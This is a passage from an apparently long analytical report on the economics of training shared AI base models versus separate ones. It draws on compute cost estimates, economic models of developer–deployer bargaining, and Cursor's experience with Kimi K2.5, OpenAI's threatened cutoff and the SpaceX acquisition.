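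Adaptation also has costs other than compute. Kourabi and Patel report that copies of websites, on which a model can practise clicking and typing, often cost about $20,000 each, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds, which comes to several million dollars. OpenAI can reuse these copies to train later models, so some of its spending on adaptation carries over even when the base model changes.

### The research behind a final run

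All the figures so far describe final runs, meaning the training that produced a released model. Developers use far more compute on other research, including trying out ideas at small scale, generating training data and training models they never release.

Denain and Wu estimated how much. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, had to disclose their research spending on compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared this with the estimated cost of the final runs for the models each company released, starting a quarter after the spending period began, since developers pay for a model's compute before releasing it. To convert a run's FLOP into dollars they used

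$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip hour}$$

The peak speed of an H800 chip, in the number format they assume for most models, is $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the run achieves, and 3600 converts seconds into hours. They put the price of a chip between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour. Training the illustrative base with 32 billion active parameters takes $2.88 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which would cost about $6.5 million at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour. Across their ranges for utilisation and price, the cost could be from $3.5 million to $16 million, so their results have wide error bars too. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

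| Company | Research spending on compute | Share spent on final runs | Total spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |

If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern, the $5.9 million for V3 and R1 would imply a total of $26 million to $61 million. Because chips often sit idle between experiments, final runs probably make up a larger share of computation, measured in FLOP, than of spending. Z.ai's total also leaves out hardware it owns, so the true share of its spending that went to final runs may be lower than 12.3%.

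This research doesn't much affect a single organisation's choice between a shared base and full-size separate models, because the lessons from one set of experiments can apply to every model it trains. It matters more when several organisations each want a base. If ten organisations shared one base instead of each doing its own research at Z.ai's ratio, they would save nine research programmes and nine final runs, or the cost of about 73 final runs.

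Small separate models may be an exception, since a developer can test them with experiments that use little compute. If the illustrative base model needed research at Z.ai's ratio while the 7-billion-parameter models needed none, sharing would save compute from the 425th task instead of the 53rd. This assumption is extreme because even small models need some research.

Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the leaders can avoid some research by reading the leaders' publications, training on their models' outputs, studying how those models behave, or simply learning that something is possible. It should then be able to spend a larger share of its compute on final runs. MiniMax seems to fit this prediction. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on, and the compute that produced Claude's answers doesn't appear in MiniMax's accounts.

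But the evidence for this is weak. Z.ai is also behind the leaders, yet its share is close to OpenAI's. Much of MiniMax's higher share comes from its Hailuo video models, and the estimate for one of them ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without these models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, about the same as Z.ai's, though that figure is somewhat too low because Denain and Wu couldn't remove video research from the total. A company that downloads open weights avoids far more spending, since it pays for neither the research behind the base model nor its final training run.

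### Whether the saving shrinks or moves

Suppose a developer wants another model that needs a full-size base and its own adaptation. Training it separately takes $B + A$, and sharing the base takes only $A$. The saving is therefore $B$, however large $A$ becomes. As a fraction of the compute for the new model, it is

$$\frac{B}{B + A}$$

The table applies this to the models above, along with Grok 4, whose launch chart suggested equal amounts of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

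| Model | Adaptation relative to the base | Saving if another such model shares the base |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 1.8% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (in chip hours) | 5.3% | 95% |
| Grok 4 | about 100% | about 50% |
| Composer 2 | about 300% | about 25% |
| Composer 2.5 | about 570% | about 15% |

Sharing a base saves the same number of FLOP however much compute goes into adaptation, but the saving is a smaller share of the total when adaptation takes more. If Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 had each had a separately trained base, together they would have taken about 10.7 times the compute of Kimi K2.5. Sharing the base reduced that to 9.7 times, a saving of 9%. If adapting each model had taken only 1% of the base's compute, sharing would have saved almost half.

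Sharing saves more compute when several uses can share the adaptation as well as the base model. Cursor trains Composer once and sells it to many software companies, none of which has to repeat the reinforcement learning. A company that then fine-tunes such a model on its own code starts from a shared model that took $B + A$ of compute to train, or 6.7 times as much as Kimi K2.5 alone. Sharing loses most of its advantage only if each task needs a large reinforcement learning stage that is useless for the others.

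The more compute a company uses to adapt a base model, the smaller the proportional increase from training its own base. A company whose adaptation takes 1% as much compute as the base did would need about 100 times as much compute to train the base too. By Cursor's figures, training its own equivalent of Kimi K2.5 would have added only 18% to the compute it used for Composer 2.5, assuming it could get the base right without much research. At Z.ai's ratio, the base and the research behind it would have taken something like 1.4 times as much compute as the adaptation.

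Cursor decided to train its next model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using 10 times the total compute. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* gives a range of 10 to 20 times and reports that the model is meant for more than coding. If the baseline is Composer 2.5, 10 times its total would be about 67 times the compute used to train Kimi K2.5, so Cursor is paying for a much larger model as well as for independence.

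For the hospital, by contrast, even the reinforcement learning run for billing codes would add only about 2% to the compute needed to train its base model, so sharing that base still saves nearly all of the compute that ten full-size models would need.

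## Economic models of who trains, who adapts and who pays

Firms may not choose the arrangement that uses the least compute, because the developer of a base model and the companies that adapt it have different interests. Economists have studied these interests with simple theoretical models of a few firms. The three described below show what follows from their assumptions, but they don't measure how large the effects are in real markets.

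### Why there might be few developers

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, start from the fact that pretraining costs far more than adapting a model or producing one more answer. A developer with more customers therefore has lower average costs (economies of scale), and one that serves more kinds of tasks can spread the cost of pretraining over all of them (economies of scope).

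If a base costs 100 and each adaptation costs 1, a developer that serves one task spends 101 on it, while a developer that serves ten spends 11 on each. The advantage of serving more tasks is much smaller if adaptation takes most of the compute, as it did for Cursor's Composer 2.5.

Rising training costs also limit how many developers can survive. If the market yields a profit of $M$ before training costs, and each developer must spend $F$ on training, at most $M/F$ developers can break even. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for leading models grew about 3.1-fold a year. If $F$ grew at that rate and $M$ only doubled each year, this maximum would fall by about a third annually. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will grow faster.

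Korinek and Vipra worry mainly about tipping, where a market with many competitors quickly ends up with one or two. Many digital platforms went through years of competition and heavy losses before this happened. AI has similar economies of scale, and its users are slow to switch. Its network effects are weaker, since one person gains little when another joins ChatGPT. Data from users can improve a model, but they don't think it is the main source of quality gains. They add that, unlike a digital platform, a developer with a better model can use it to build the next one faster, which could widen its lead.

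Korinek and Vipra's own evidence, however, shows a competitive market, at least for 2024. In September 2023 they had described a market led by GPT-4 alone. A year later, 14 companies had models ranked above the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard. xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% in under 18 months. They describe this as close to Bertrand competition, in which firms with near-identical products undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer.

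But Bertrand prices leave nothing to pay for pretraining, so they can't last unless developers have other income or patient investors. The platform comparison also predicts fast entry and low prices before a market tips. Korinek and Vipra see signs of a shake-out in the deals through which larger companies absorbed much of Inflection AI, Adept and Character.ai. Two years later, Google's model came first on one version of the legal benchmarks discussed above and Meta's came first on another. That is some evidence against tipping so far, though it covers only one field.

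Korinek and Vipra also worry about vertical integration, where one company controls several stages of production. A developer that owns chips and data, or the office software through which people use its model, could deny rivals those inputs or customers. In 2024, for example, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while building competing models. But integration can also lower prices. If a developer and a deployer each add a 20% markup, customers pay 44% above cost, whereas a combined firm might add only one markup.

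### Splitting revenue and effort

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, model the bargain between a developer and a deployer. The two first agree on the developer's share of revenue, $\delta$. The developer then builds a base with performance $\alpha_0$, and the deployer improves it to $\alpha_1$. In the simplest version, revenue equals $\alpha_1$ and costs are quadratic, so each further improvement costs more than the last. The developer pays $c_0\alpha_0^2$ and the deployer pays $c_1(\alpha_1-\alpha_0)^2$. Their best choices are

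$$\alpha_0 = \frac{\delta}{2c_0} \qquad\qquad \alpha_1 - \alpha_0 = \frac{1-\delta}{2c_1}$$

Each firm invests more when it keeps more of the revenue, so a developer can lose by taking too large a share. The table shows what happens if the same improvement costs the deployer half as much as the developer ($c_0 = 1/600$ and $c_1 = 1/1200$).

| Developer's share | Revenue | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
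|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 150 | 0 |
| 67% | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| 33% | 500 | 150 | 200 |
| 0% | 600 | 0 | 300 |

A developer that could dictate terms would take two-thirds and leave the rest to give the deployer a reason to improve the product. Combined profit is highest when the developer takes one-third. Laufer and colleagues compare several rules for choosing a split, but present them as ideas about fairness or joint benefit, so the model doesn't predict which split real firms will reach.

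In the last row, the deployer does best by paying the developer nothing and building the whole product itself. This result rests on a fragile assumption that the deployer's costs, in this version, depend only on the size of the improvement and not on the quality of the base. In practice, adaptation often needs a good base. As the billing-code example showed, reinforcement learning can hardly begin with a model that never gets an answer right.

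Another result is that product performance is highest when the lower-cost firm gets all the revenue, but this holds only for quadratic costs. If costs rise more steeply, sharing some of the revenue produces a better product. The finding that even a dominant firm may gain by sharing is more believable, since it requires only that the other firm's effort matters and responds to payment.

Laufer and colleagues also consider many deployers and sort them into three groups. Contributors improve the base before selling a product, as a company might by fine-tuning it for billing codes. Free-riders sell it unchanged, perhaps for translating leaflets, and still pay the developer its share. Abstainers don't use it, as might be the case for a genetics laboratory. The grouping holds for a wide range of costs, provided that each deployer's profit has a single peak as it invests more. But with the quadratic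 costs above, the first small improvement costs almost nothing, so every deployer with a share of revenue contributes. Free-riding appears only when even a small improvement is expensive.

### How open weights cap a developer's price

In the basic economic model in *Fine-Tuning Games*, a deployer that rejects the developer's terms earns nothing. If open weights are available, the deployer can still earn something by building on them.

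Suppose a product is worth 100 to a deployer if it uses a closed base and 85 if it uses an open one. Adaptation costs 30 either way. Before any fee, the deployer makes 70 with the closed base and 55 with the open one, so it will pay at most 15 for the closed base. If the open version is worth 95, it will pay at most 5. In general,

$$\text{highest fee} = (V_c - A_c) - (V_o - A_o)$$

where $V$ is the product's value, $A$ is the cost of adaptation and all other costs of using the base apart from the fee, and the subscripts stand for closed and open. This applies when the open version is worth building at all. If adaptation cost 90, the open version would lose money, and the highest fee would be 10, which is all that the closed version earns.

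The fee therefore depends on the developer's lead over the open model. If both bases improve by 10, the highest fee stays at 15 and the deployer or its customers get the whole benefit. The highest fee rises if the open model costs more to use. A deployer that has to spend 10 more to run the open model itself would pay up to 25 for the closed one.

A developer with 100 such customers could collect at most 1,500 with a lead of 15, and 500 with a lead of 5. If the base cost 1,000 to train, a developer with the smaller lead couldn't recover that cost, however useful the products were. Korinek and Vipra expect that safety risks might eventually rule out open release of the most capable models. The cap on what a developer could collect would then depend on rival closed models and on older open weights, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

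### How open an incumbent should be

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) examines how much an established developer should help others adapt its model. It treats openness as a scale that includes documentation, tools and usage rights as well as weights, and assumes that the developer charges for running the model, as Alibaba does for its open Qwen models.

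The model has two periods. In the first, the incumbent developer chooses a high or a low fee and a level of openness, and a deployer decides how much to invest in adaptation. In the second, an entrant offers a rival model, and the deployer chooses between them. Openness makes the incumbent's model easier to adapt now, but the same public tools and information make the entrant's model easier to adapt later. The deployer also gains experience that helps only with the incumbent's model. It stays with the incumbent if

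$$kQ_1 \geq \eta_1$$

where $Q_1$ is its first-period adaptation effort, $k$ is the value of the resulting experience and $\eta_1$ is the incumbent's openness.

The incumbent has three possible strategies. The table applies Xu and colleagues' formulas to one of their examples, in which full openness is 1.5 and the two possible fees are 2.5 and 0.5.

| Value of experience ($k$) | Strategy | First fee | Openness | First-period adaptation | Supplier in second period |
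|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | Entrant |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | Incumbent |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | 5.1 | Incumbent |

When experience is worth little, keeping the deployer would be too expensive, so the incumbent earns what it can while it has no competitor. When experience is worth more, the incumbent limits openness to make leaving harder. When it is worth more still, the incumbent does better by charging little, so that the deployer builds up enough experience to stay.

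A law that requires full openness can therefore backfire. The deployer will leave regardless of the incumbent's fee, so the incumbent no longer profits from keeping it low and raises it. Xu and colleagues call this outcome an openness trap when the resulting harm in the first period exceeds the benefit from easier adaptation in the second.

The trap is narrow in their example. At $k = 0.25$, the law cuts first-period adaptation from 5.1 to 3.1, but total welfare (all profits plus the benefit to users) still rises from 145 to 154. Welfare falls only when $k$ is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the highest value the analysis allows. Xu and colleagues also show that the trap can disappear if experience carries over to the entrant's model.

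The results also depend on assuming that the incumbent can choose only between two fees, the entrant always charges the lower one, and both base models are equally capable. The deployer is also assumed to ignore the future when it decides how much to adapt. A real deployer might invest less in experience that ties it to one supplier, and it could switch to a clearly better rival regardless of openness.

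Merging the incumbent with the deployer removes the fee between them, which encourages adaptation, but in the main version it also prevents the deployer from switching to the entrant. With the numbers above, a merger reduces welfare by 27% at $k = 0.10$ and raises it by 40% at $k = 0.25$. This fits Korinek and Vipra's view that vertical integration has both benefits and dangers. It also suggests that the effect on welfare depends on how good an alternative the deployer loses.

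A subsidy for using the model can also leave the deployer paying more, even after the subsidy is counted. In another example, a subsidy of 0.5 leads the incumbent to raise its fee from 0.8 to 2.5 and reduce openness. This happens only when $k$ is between about 0.180 and 0.187, and the example allows only two fees, which makes such jumps more likely.

### One developer with two competing deployers

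In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) study two deployers that use the same base model and compete for customers. The model's developer first sets one fee for fine-tuning and another for each use of the model. The deployers then choose how much data to fine-tune on, see each other's product quality and set their prices. Demand for a product falls linearly with its price and rises with its quality.

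Stronger price competition among deployers may not benefit customers. It lowers prices, but it also reduces what a deployer earns from each customer that a better product attracts, so the deployer fine-tunes less. The developer responds by lowering its fine-tuning fee, but when fine-tuning is cheap, this only partly offsets the drop in fine-tuning.

Let $c_F$ measure the developer's compute cost for fine-tuning and $c_V$ the deployer's cost of preparing data. In the model, customers gain from price competition only if $c_F + 2c_V$ is high enough. For example, suppose there is no competition on quality, and customers go from ignoring the price gap between the deployers to responding to it as strongly as to the price itself. Their benefit then falls by 4% if $c_F + 2c_V$ is 0.8 and rises by 55% if it is 2.

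Compute subsidies always help customers, but the benefit can exceed the public cost only under the opposite condition, when $c_F + 2c_V$ is low. (The paper's formal results and abstract agree on these conditions, though one passage of its policy advice reverses them.) Stronger competition on quality always benefits customers and the developer but hurts the deployers, because they have to spend more on fine-tuning.

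Price competition can raise the deployers' profits if the developer lowers its fees enough. Cheaper compute can reduce their profits when fine-tuning is still expensive, because it leads them to prepare more data and the developer may then charge more for each use of the improved products.

All these results assume that the developer has no competitor. Qian and colleagues' leading example is Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which both fine-tuned OpenAI's models. Both have since built models on open weights from China, as described above. This alternative would leave OpenAI less free to adjust its fees as the economic model predicts. The economic model also takes the quality of the base model as given, so it can't be used to determine whether tougher competition among deployers would lead a developer to train a better one.

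### Racing and waiting

If a developer's fees depend on its lead over rivals, it can't charge more for an improvement that they make too. Suppose two developers have equal models and competition keeps their fees at running cost. Either can spend 6 to make its model worth 10 more to a customer. If only one does, it can charge 10 above running cost and make a profit of 4. If both do, competition still keeps fees at running cost and each loses 6.

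Each developer therefore wants to invest only if the other holds back. In one stable outcome, a leader invests and a follower waits. In another, neither knows what the other will do, and each invests with a probability of 40%. Both then invest 16% of the time, and their average profit is zero because competition for the lead uses up its full value. Korinek and Vipra warn that this pressure may also lead developers to skimp on safety research.

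Waiting also makes training cheaper. At the threefold annual efficiency gain mentioned earlier, a developer that waits a year can build an equally good base with a third of the compute. It can learn from the leader's products too, or distil from them. But a developer that only catches up can't charge much for access, so waiting is most attractive to companies that earn money elsewhere. Korinek and Vipra explain Meta's release of its Llama weights this way. Meta had started late and its first Llama was clearly behind the leaders, but it made its money from advertising.

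Copying can also discourage the leader from investing in improvements. In the example, if the follower can copy the improvement halfway through its useful life, the leader earns 5 instead of 10 and no longer recovers the 6 it spent. This gives leaders a reason to keep their methods secret, and Korinek and Vipra report that AI labs published less once competition became fierce.

The accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai gave only weak evidence that followers save much. A follower may still need to do a lot of its own research to use what it learns from others.

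### Pooling compute and sharing a base

A developer with many products has a reason to invest more in their shared base. In the simplest version of *Fine-Tuning Games*, the developer's best investment depends on the sum of its revenue shares. With one deployer and a two-thirds share, the developer in the table builds a base with performance 200. With ten such deployers, it would build one with performance 2,000, because each improvement earns it revenue from all ten. This assumes that improving the base helps every product equally and that revenue never levels off.

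Disclosed spending fits only part of this account. Developers sell many products built on one base model, but only a small share of OpenAI's spending on research compute, for example, went to final training runs.

Rivals could also pay for a base model together. Suppose each of two companies would otherwise spend 60 on its own base and have an even chance of gaining a lead worth $L$. A joint base saves each company 30 but costs it an expected $L/2$, because neither can lead. They should cooperate only if $L$ is below 60. $L$ is probably much larger than the saving for leading developers, whose fees depend on being ahead, but it may be close to zero for hospitals in different cities.

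The hospitals would also have to settle who pays for the base. Suppose it costs 100 and is worth 20 to each of ten hospitals. It is worth 200 to them together, but no hospital would pay for it alone. If the base has open weights, each hospital does best when the other nine pay. They could restrict access to members, or a government could pay, as in the Korean project mentioned earlier. SpaceX now owns Cursor, so Cursor's plan to train a model with SpaceX's AI division doesn't test whether rivals would cooperate.

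### Keeping several suppliers

After a deployer has adapted a closed model, the developer may be able to charge it more. In the price-cap example, the closed developer could charge 15. If moving the product to the open base would now cost the deployer another 20, the developer can raise the fee to 35. The deployer could prevent that increase of 20 by spending 5 to keep an open version ready.

In Xu and colleagues' model, an incumbent charges a low first fee only if it expects to keep the deployer, so a deployer that can leave easily may pay 2.5 at the start instead of 0.5. The ability to switch matters more when the contract is long or the supplier might withdraw the model.

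Some deployers avoid committing to one base model. Xu and colleagues note that Cursor's product combines models from several developers, and Thomson Reuters has changed the base of its legal model many times. Neither example shows that switching lowered fees. A company may use several models simply because they are good at different things.

### A market of separate specialist models

With separate models, each task would have its own competition. Suppose two equally matched developers compete in ten tasks. If the outcomes are independent, one developer or the other wins all ten about one time in 500. If the tasks share a base and its quality decides every outcome, the developer with the better base always wins all ten. When the transfer gap is large, the real situation is somewhere between these extremes.

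Separate models would also weaken the feedback loop that concerns Korinek and Vipra, because a lead in a task such as translating leaflets would not help a developer build its next model, although a lead in programming still could. Entry would also be cheaper, because a newcomer could train one small model instead of a large general one.

The same company could still lead in many tasks. DeepMind built both AlphaFold and GraphCast, which share no weights and produce different kinds of output, but its researchers, chips and money carried over from one project to the next.

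## What companies and governments have chosen to do

Cursor has tried most of the arrangements that economists model. During 2026 it resold competitors' models, adapted a Chinese open model, nearly lost access to OpenAI's models and became part of a company that trains its own models. It is only one company, but journalists and its own engineers have documented its choices unusually well.

### Buying models from competitors

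OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers whose models Cursor resold, also sell programming tools to the same customers. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) argues that Cursor's prices and profit margins therefore depended on its competitors. In March 2026 Cursor had more than a million daily users, but it reportedly lost money on individual subscriptions and relied on corporate contracts to make up the difference.

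Cursor reportedly estimated that one $200-a-month subscription to Anthropic's Claude Code could use about $5,000 of compute. A reseller that paid the full cost of that use would have to charge 25 times as much to break even. But the estimate comes from a competitor and describes how much a subscriber can use rather than what the average subscriber uses. Anthropic could still make money if most subscribers use far less.

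That month, Cursor released Composer 2, a model whose price it could set itself. The table shows the list prices and scores that The Decoder collected, along with the price of a job with a million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens.

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Price of the job | Score on CursorBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | $0.50 | $2.50 | $0.75 | 61.3 |
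| Composer 2 Fast | $1.50 | $7.50 | $2.25 | same model quality, according to Cursor |
| GPT-5.4 (short texts) | $2.50 | $15.00 | $4.00 | 63.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $7.50 | 58.2 |

Composer 2 would do the same work for a tenth of the price of Claude Opus 4.6 if both used the same number of tokens, but models differ in how many they need, and Cursor designed the test. Prices per task account for differences in token use. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 in fast mode averaged $0.44 a task, while Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting averaged $4.14.

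Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger attributed the low cost to a narrow focus on code, saying this allowed a smaller model. "It won't help you do your taxes," he said. Composer 2 has exactly as many parameters as its general base, Kimi K2.5, and takes as much compute per token, but specialising may have let a model of that size compete with larger ones. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes Composer 2 as probably smaller than other companies' models of similar ability.

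Adaptation can also reduce the number of tokens a model needs. Cursor trained Composer 2 to summarise its progress in about 1,000 tokens when its context window fills up, using reinforcement learning that rewards summaries that help the model finish the task. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, Cursor claims that this method uses a fifth as many tokens as carefully prompted summaries and causes half as many errors.

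### The base that Cursor didn't mention

Cursor's launch announcement didn't say that Composer 2 was built on another company's model. A developer found out within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through his own server, where he saw that the model's internal name contained "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor then confirmed the connection, and Sanger called the omission "a miss". In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush named the base model and thanked the team behind it.

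The Decoder argues that Cursor didn't name Kimi because doing so would have meant admitting that it couldn't build a comparable base model itself. VentureBeat writes that Cursor's valuation of nearly $30 billion depended on its reputation as a research company, and that some customers would have worried about a Chinese supplier. Both explanations are plausible, but they are journalists' inferences, since Cursor gave no reason.

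VentureBeat also offers reasons why an American company would choose a Chinese base model. Meta had postponed its largest Llama 4 model indefinitely, and VentureBeat considers the two it did release weak. Google's largest open Gemma 3 model had 27 billion parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses only 5.1 billion parameters on each token, compared with Kimi K2.5's 32 billion. VentureBeat also claims that OpenAI's open models tend to lose abilities under heavy further training, but the only evidence it cites is their reputation among developers. Cursor may have had other reasons, such as price or help from Fireworks AI, which hosts the model.

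Thomson Reuters and Harvey also adapted Chinese models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. Three companies are too few to estimate what share of Western products use Chinese bases, but they show that firms in sensitive fields such as law will accept a Chinese base when it performs well enough. The supply of base models could also change quickly. Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Super, with 12 billion active parameters, eight days before Composer 2, and published its training data and methods along with the weights.

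An open base also has to be recent enough to compete. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by about four months. A company that takes another two months to adapt an open base, as Harvey did with Kimi K3, would launch with a base about six months behind. Its adaptation has to make up for that gap on the tasks its customers care about. It might do so for Cursor's programmers or Harvey's lawyers, but an average lag across many tests isn't enough to tell for any particular job.

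### What Moonshot's licence asked for

Open weights can come with conditions. Moonshot released the first Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a standard permissive licence with one added paragraph, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. It requires a company to prominently display "Kimi K2" in any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The condition also covers derivative models. Kimi K2.5 also came with a modified version of the permissive licence.

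Cursor was well above that revenue threshold. According to AI Central's *Access Revoked*, its annualised revenue grew from $1 billion, or about $83 million a month, to roughly $4 billion in the year before SpaceX bought it. VentureBeat therefore suggests that Cursor may have breached the licence at launch.

That isn't certain, because Cursor may have had different terms. Moonshot said in a statement, quoted by Willison, that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI under an "authorized commercial partnership". Such an agreement could have replaced the public licence, but neither company seems to have published one. Moonshot congratulated Cursor instead of complaining, which made sense because the publicity probably did more for Moonshot's reputation than a line of text in Cursor's interface would have.

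Moonshot's next licence was stricter. A company that hosts models for others must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially if its revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million over any twelve months. The previous licence required a label instead of an agreement, and its threshold was $20 million a month. The new threshold is one-twelfth of that, although it applies only to hosting businesses.

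Hosting companies are the most likely to undercut Moonshot, because they can sell access to the same model without paying to train it. They hadn't done so when Kimi K3 came out. Willison found seven providers offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at about Moonshot's price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. They may have been paying Moonshot a fee. The model's size, 2.8 trillion parameters and 1.56 terabytes, may also have left them little room to charge less.

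Open weights give a deployer lasting control over one version of a model but not over its successors. Cursor can keep using Kimi K2.5 whatever Moonshot does next, but a company that needs the best open base every year must accept each new model's terms.

### OpenAI's threat to cut off Cursor

In April 2026, SpaceX obtained the right either to buy Cursor for $60 billion or to pay it $10 billion for joint work. It completed the purchase on 14 August. SpaceX had already absorbed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, so Cursor, an OpenAI customer, now belonged to an OpenAI rival.

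Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would end the contract, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract provided for, which came to 76 days, and that Cursor would get no new models in the meantime.

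OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to follow its terms of service. After Musk bought Twitter, OpenAI said, the company broke a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms by distilling OpenAI's models. OpenAI also argued that it had to be stricter about who used Astra, its next model, because of the model's abilities.

These reasons may be sincere, but OpenAI also had others. Musk had spent years fighting the company in court, and Cursor was now helping a competitor build models. The public evidence doesn't show how much OpenAI was motivated by concern about misuse and how much by an interest in weakening a rival, since either would have led to the same decision.

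Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that the company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He also said that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Users could still have connected their own OpenAI accounts or used cloud services such as Microsoft Azure. On the same day, Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, AI Central reports.

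A company with several suppliers can survive the loss of one. But 5% of traffic could be a larger share of revenue or of the hardest tasks, and Truell had good reason to play down the damage. The figure also doesn't measure how much Cursor depended on Anthropic. Cursor's users could switch models from a menu, whereas a company that had fine-tuned one closed model would have had 76 days to adapt another, only slightly longer than Harvey's training run.

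OpenAI didn't carry out the threat. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access, and as of 30 November it hadn't said for how long, according to Engadget. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) describes a new agreement that the two companies announced on 2 December. The tool, by then called Grok Build, would get the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the deal strengthened protections on the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical work by both teams had made it possible.

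The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) notes that neither company disclosed the price. They also did not explain the protections. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays some unconfirmed guesses from TechCrunch about the companies' motives. OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before listing its shares. SpaceX may have wanted to keep a popular feature in a product it had just bought, or to win OpenAI as a customer for its data centres.

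The episode shows that a developer can use its contract to put a deployer's access in doubt, in this case for 96 days. It doesn't show that the developer can raise its price by doing so, because nobody outside the two companies knows who paid whom. Without the terms, researchers also can't use the episode to test economic models of switching costs.

Similar disputes had happened before. In June 2025, Anthropic restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, another programming tool, amid reports that OpenAI might buy it. Two months later, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access after finding that OpenAI staff had used Claude for internal benchmarking. AI Central presents both decisions as enforcement of Anthropic's ban on using its models to build competing systems, but that explanation fits the OpenAI case better than the Windsurf one. With Windsurf, as with Cursor, the trigger was the customer's current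 or potential owner. A deployer can't protect itself from that risk by following the rules, but it can negotiate a longer notice period.

### Moving towards pretraining, and away from it

Cursor had been vulnerable because it bought its base model from another company, and SpaceX gave it the computing capacity to train its own. Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* reports that Cursor justified the sale largely on these grounds, saying it could now build better models and offer them at lower cost.

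The first joint model, Grok 4.5, came out in July 2026, before the purchase was complete. SpaceX's AI division trained it on tens of thousands of Nvidia chips, and Cursor described it as its first model for more than software, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026). At $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, the job in the table above would cost $2.60. That is less than GPT-5.4's $4.00 but more than three times Composer 2's $0.75. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Composer 2.5 kept Composer 2's standard price. The company's own large model therefore wasn't its cheapest at first, although Grok 4.5 may do more for the money.

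Cursor also gave up its independence as a company to get this capacity. It no longer depends on Moonshot for its next base, but it now depends on SpaceX, and it nearly lost access to OpenAI's models because SpaceX owns it. Training a base hasn't led Cursor to stop buying from other developers, and its tool still offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Character.ai, which makes chatbots for entertainment, had pretrained its own models. In August 2024, when Google hired its founders, the company announced that it would make more use of other developers' models and put more of its resources into post-training. It said it was doing so because many more pretrained models had become available. The loss of its founders explains the decision equally well, so the decision is weak evidence that pretraining was no longer worth the cost.

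Companies seem to move towards pretraining when they can get very large amounts of compute cheaply or through an owner, and away from it when they can't. This is consistent with the relative costs, since pretraining adds proportionally less to the costs of a company that already adapts models as heavily as Cursor does.

### Why some developers publish weights and others restrict them

Moonshot, Nvidia and Meta can each give away the weights of a base model because they sell something else that becomes more valuable. Moonshot sells access to its models and gets attention abroad when companies such as Cursor adopt them. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains whenever more companies train and run models, whoever supplies the base. Meta released Llama while earning its money from advertising.

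OpenAI and Anthropic earn much more directly from access to their best models, so copying threatens them more. Distillation is cheap compared with developing a leading model. If each of the 13 million exchanges that MiniMax allegedly collected from Claude had produced 1,000 tokens, buying that output at Claude Opus 4.6's list price would have cost

$$1.3 \times 10^7 \times 1{,}000 \times \frac{\$25}{10^6} = \$325{,}000$$

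plus the cost of the prompts. A developer can't prevent distillation through pricing, because a price high enough to deter a competitor would drive away ordinary customers first. It has to rely on contracts, on monitoring unusual use and on refusing to serve particular companies.

Contracts also have limited power to prevent distillation. According to AI Central, Musk called the practice an industry standard, even though OpenAI points out that xAI's own terms contain a similar ban. Musk was defending his own company, so his remark is poor evidence of how common distillation is. If most developers do train on each other's outputs, such bans mainly give each developer grounds to cut off a customer when it chooses.

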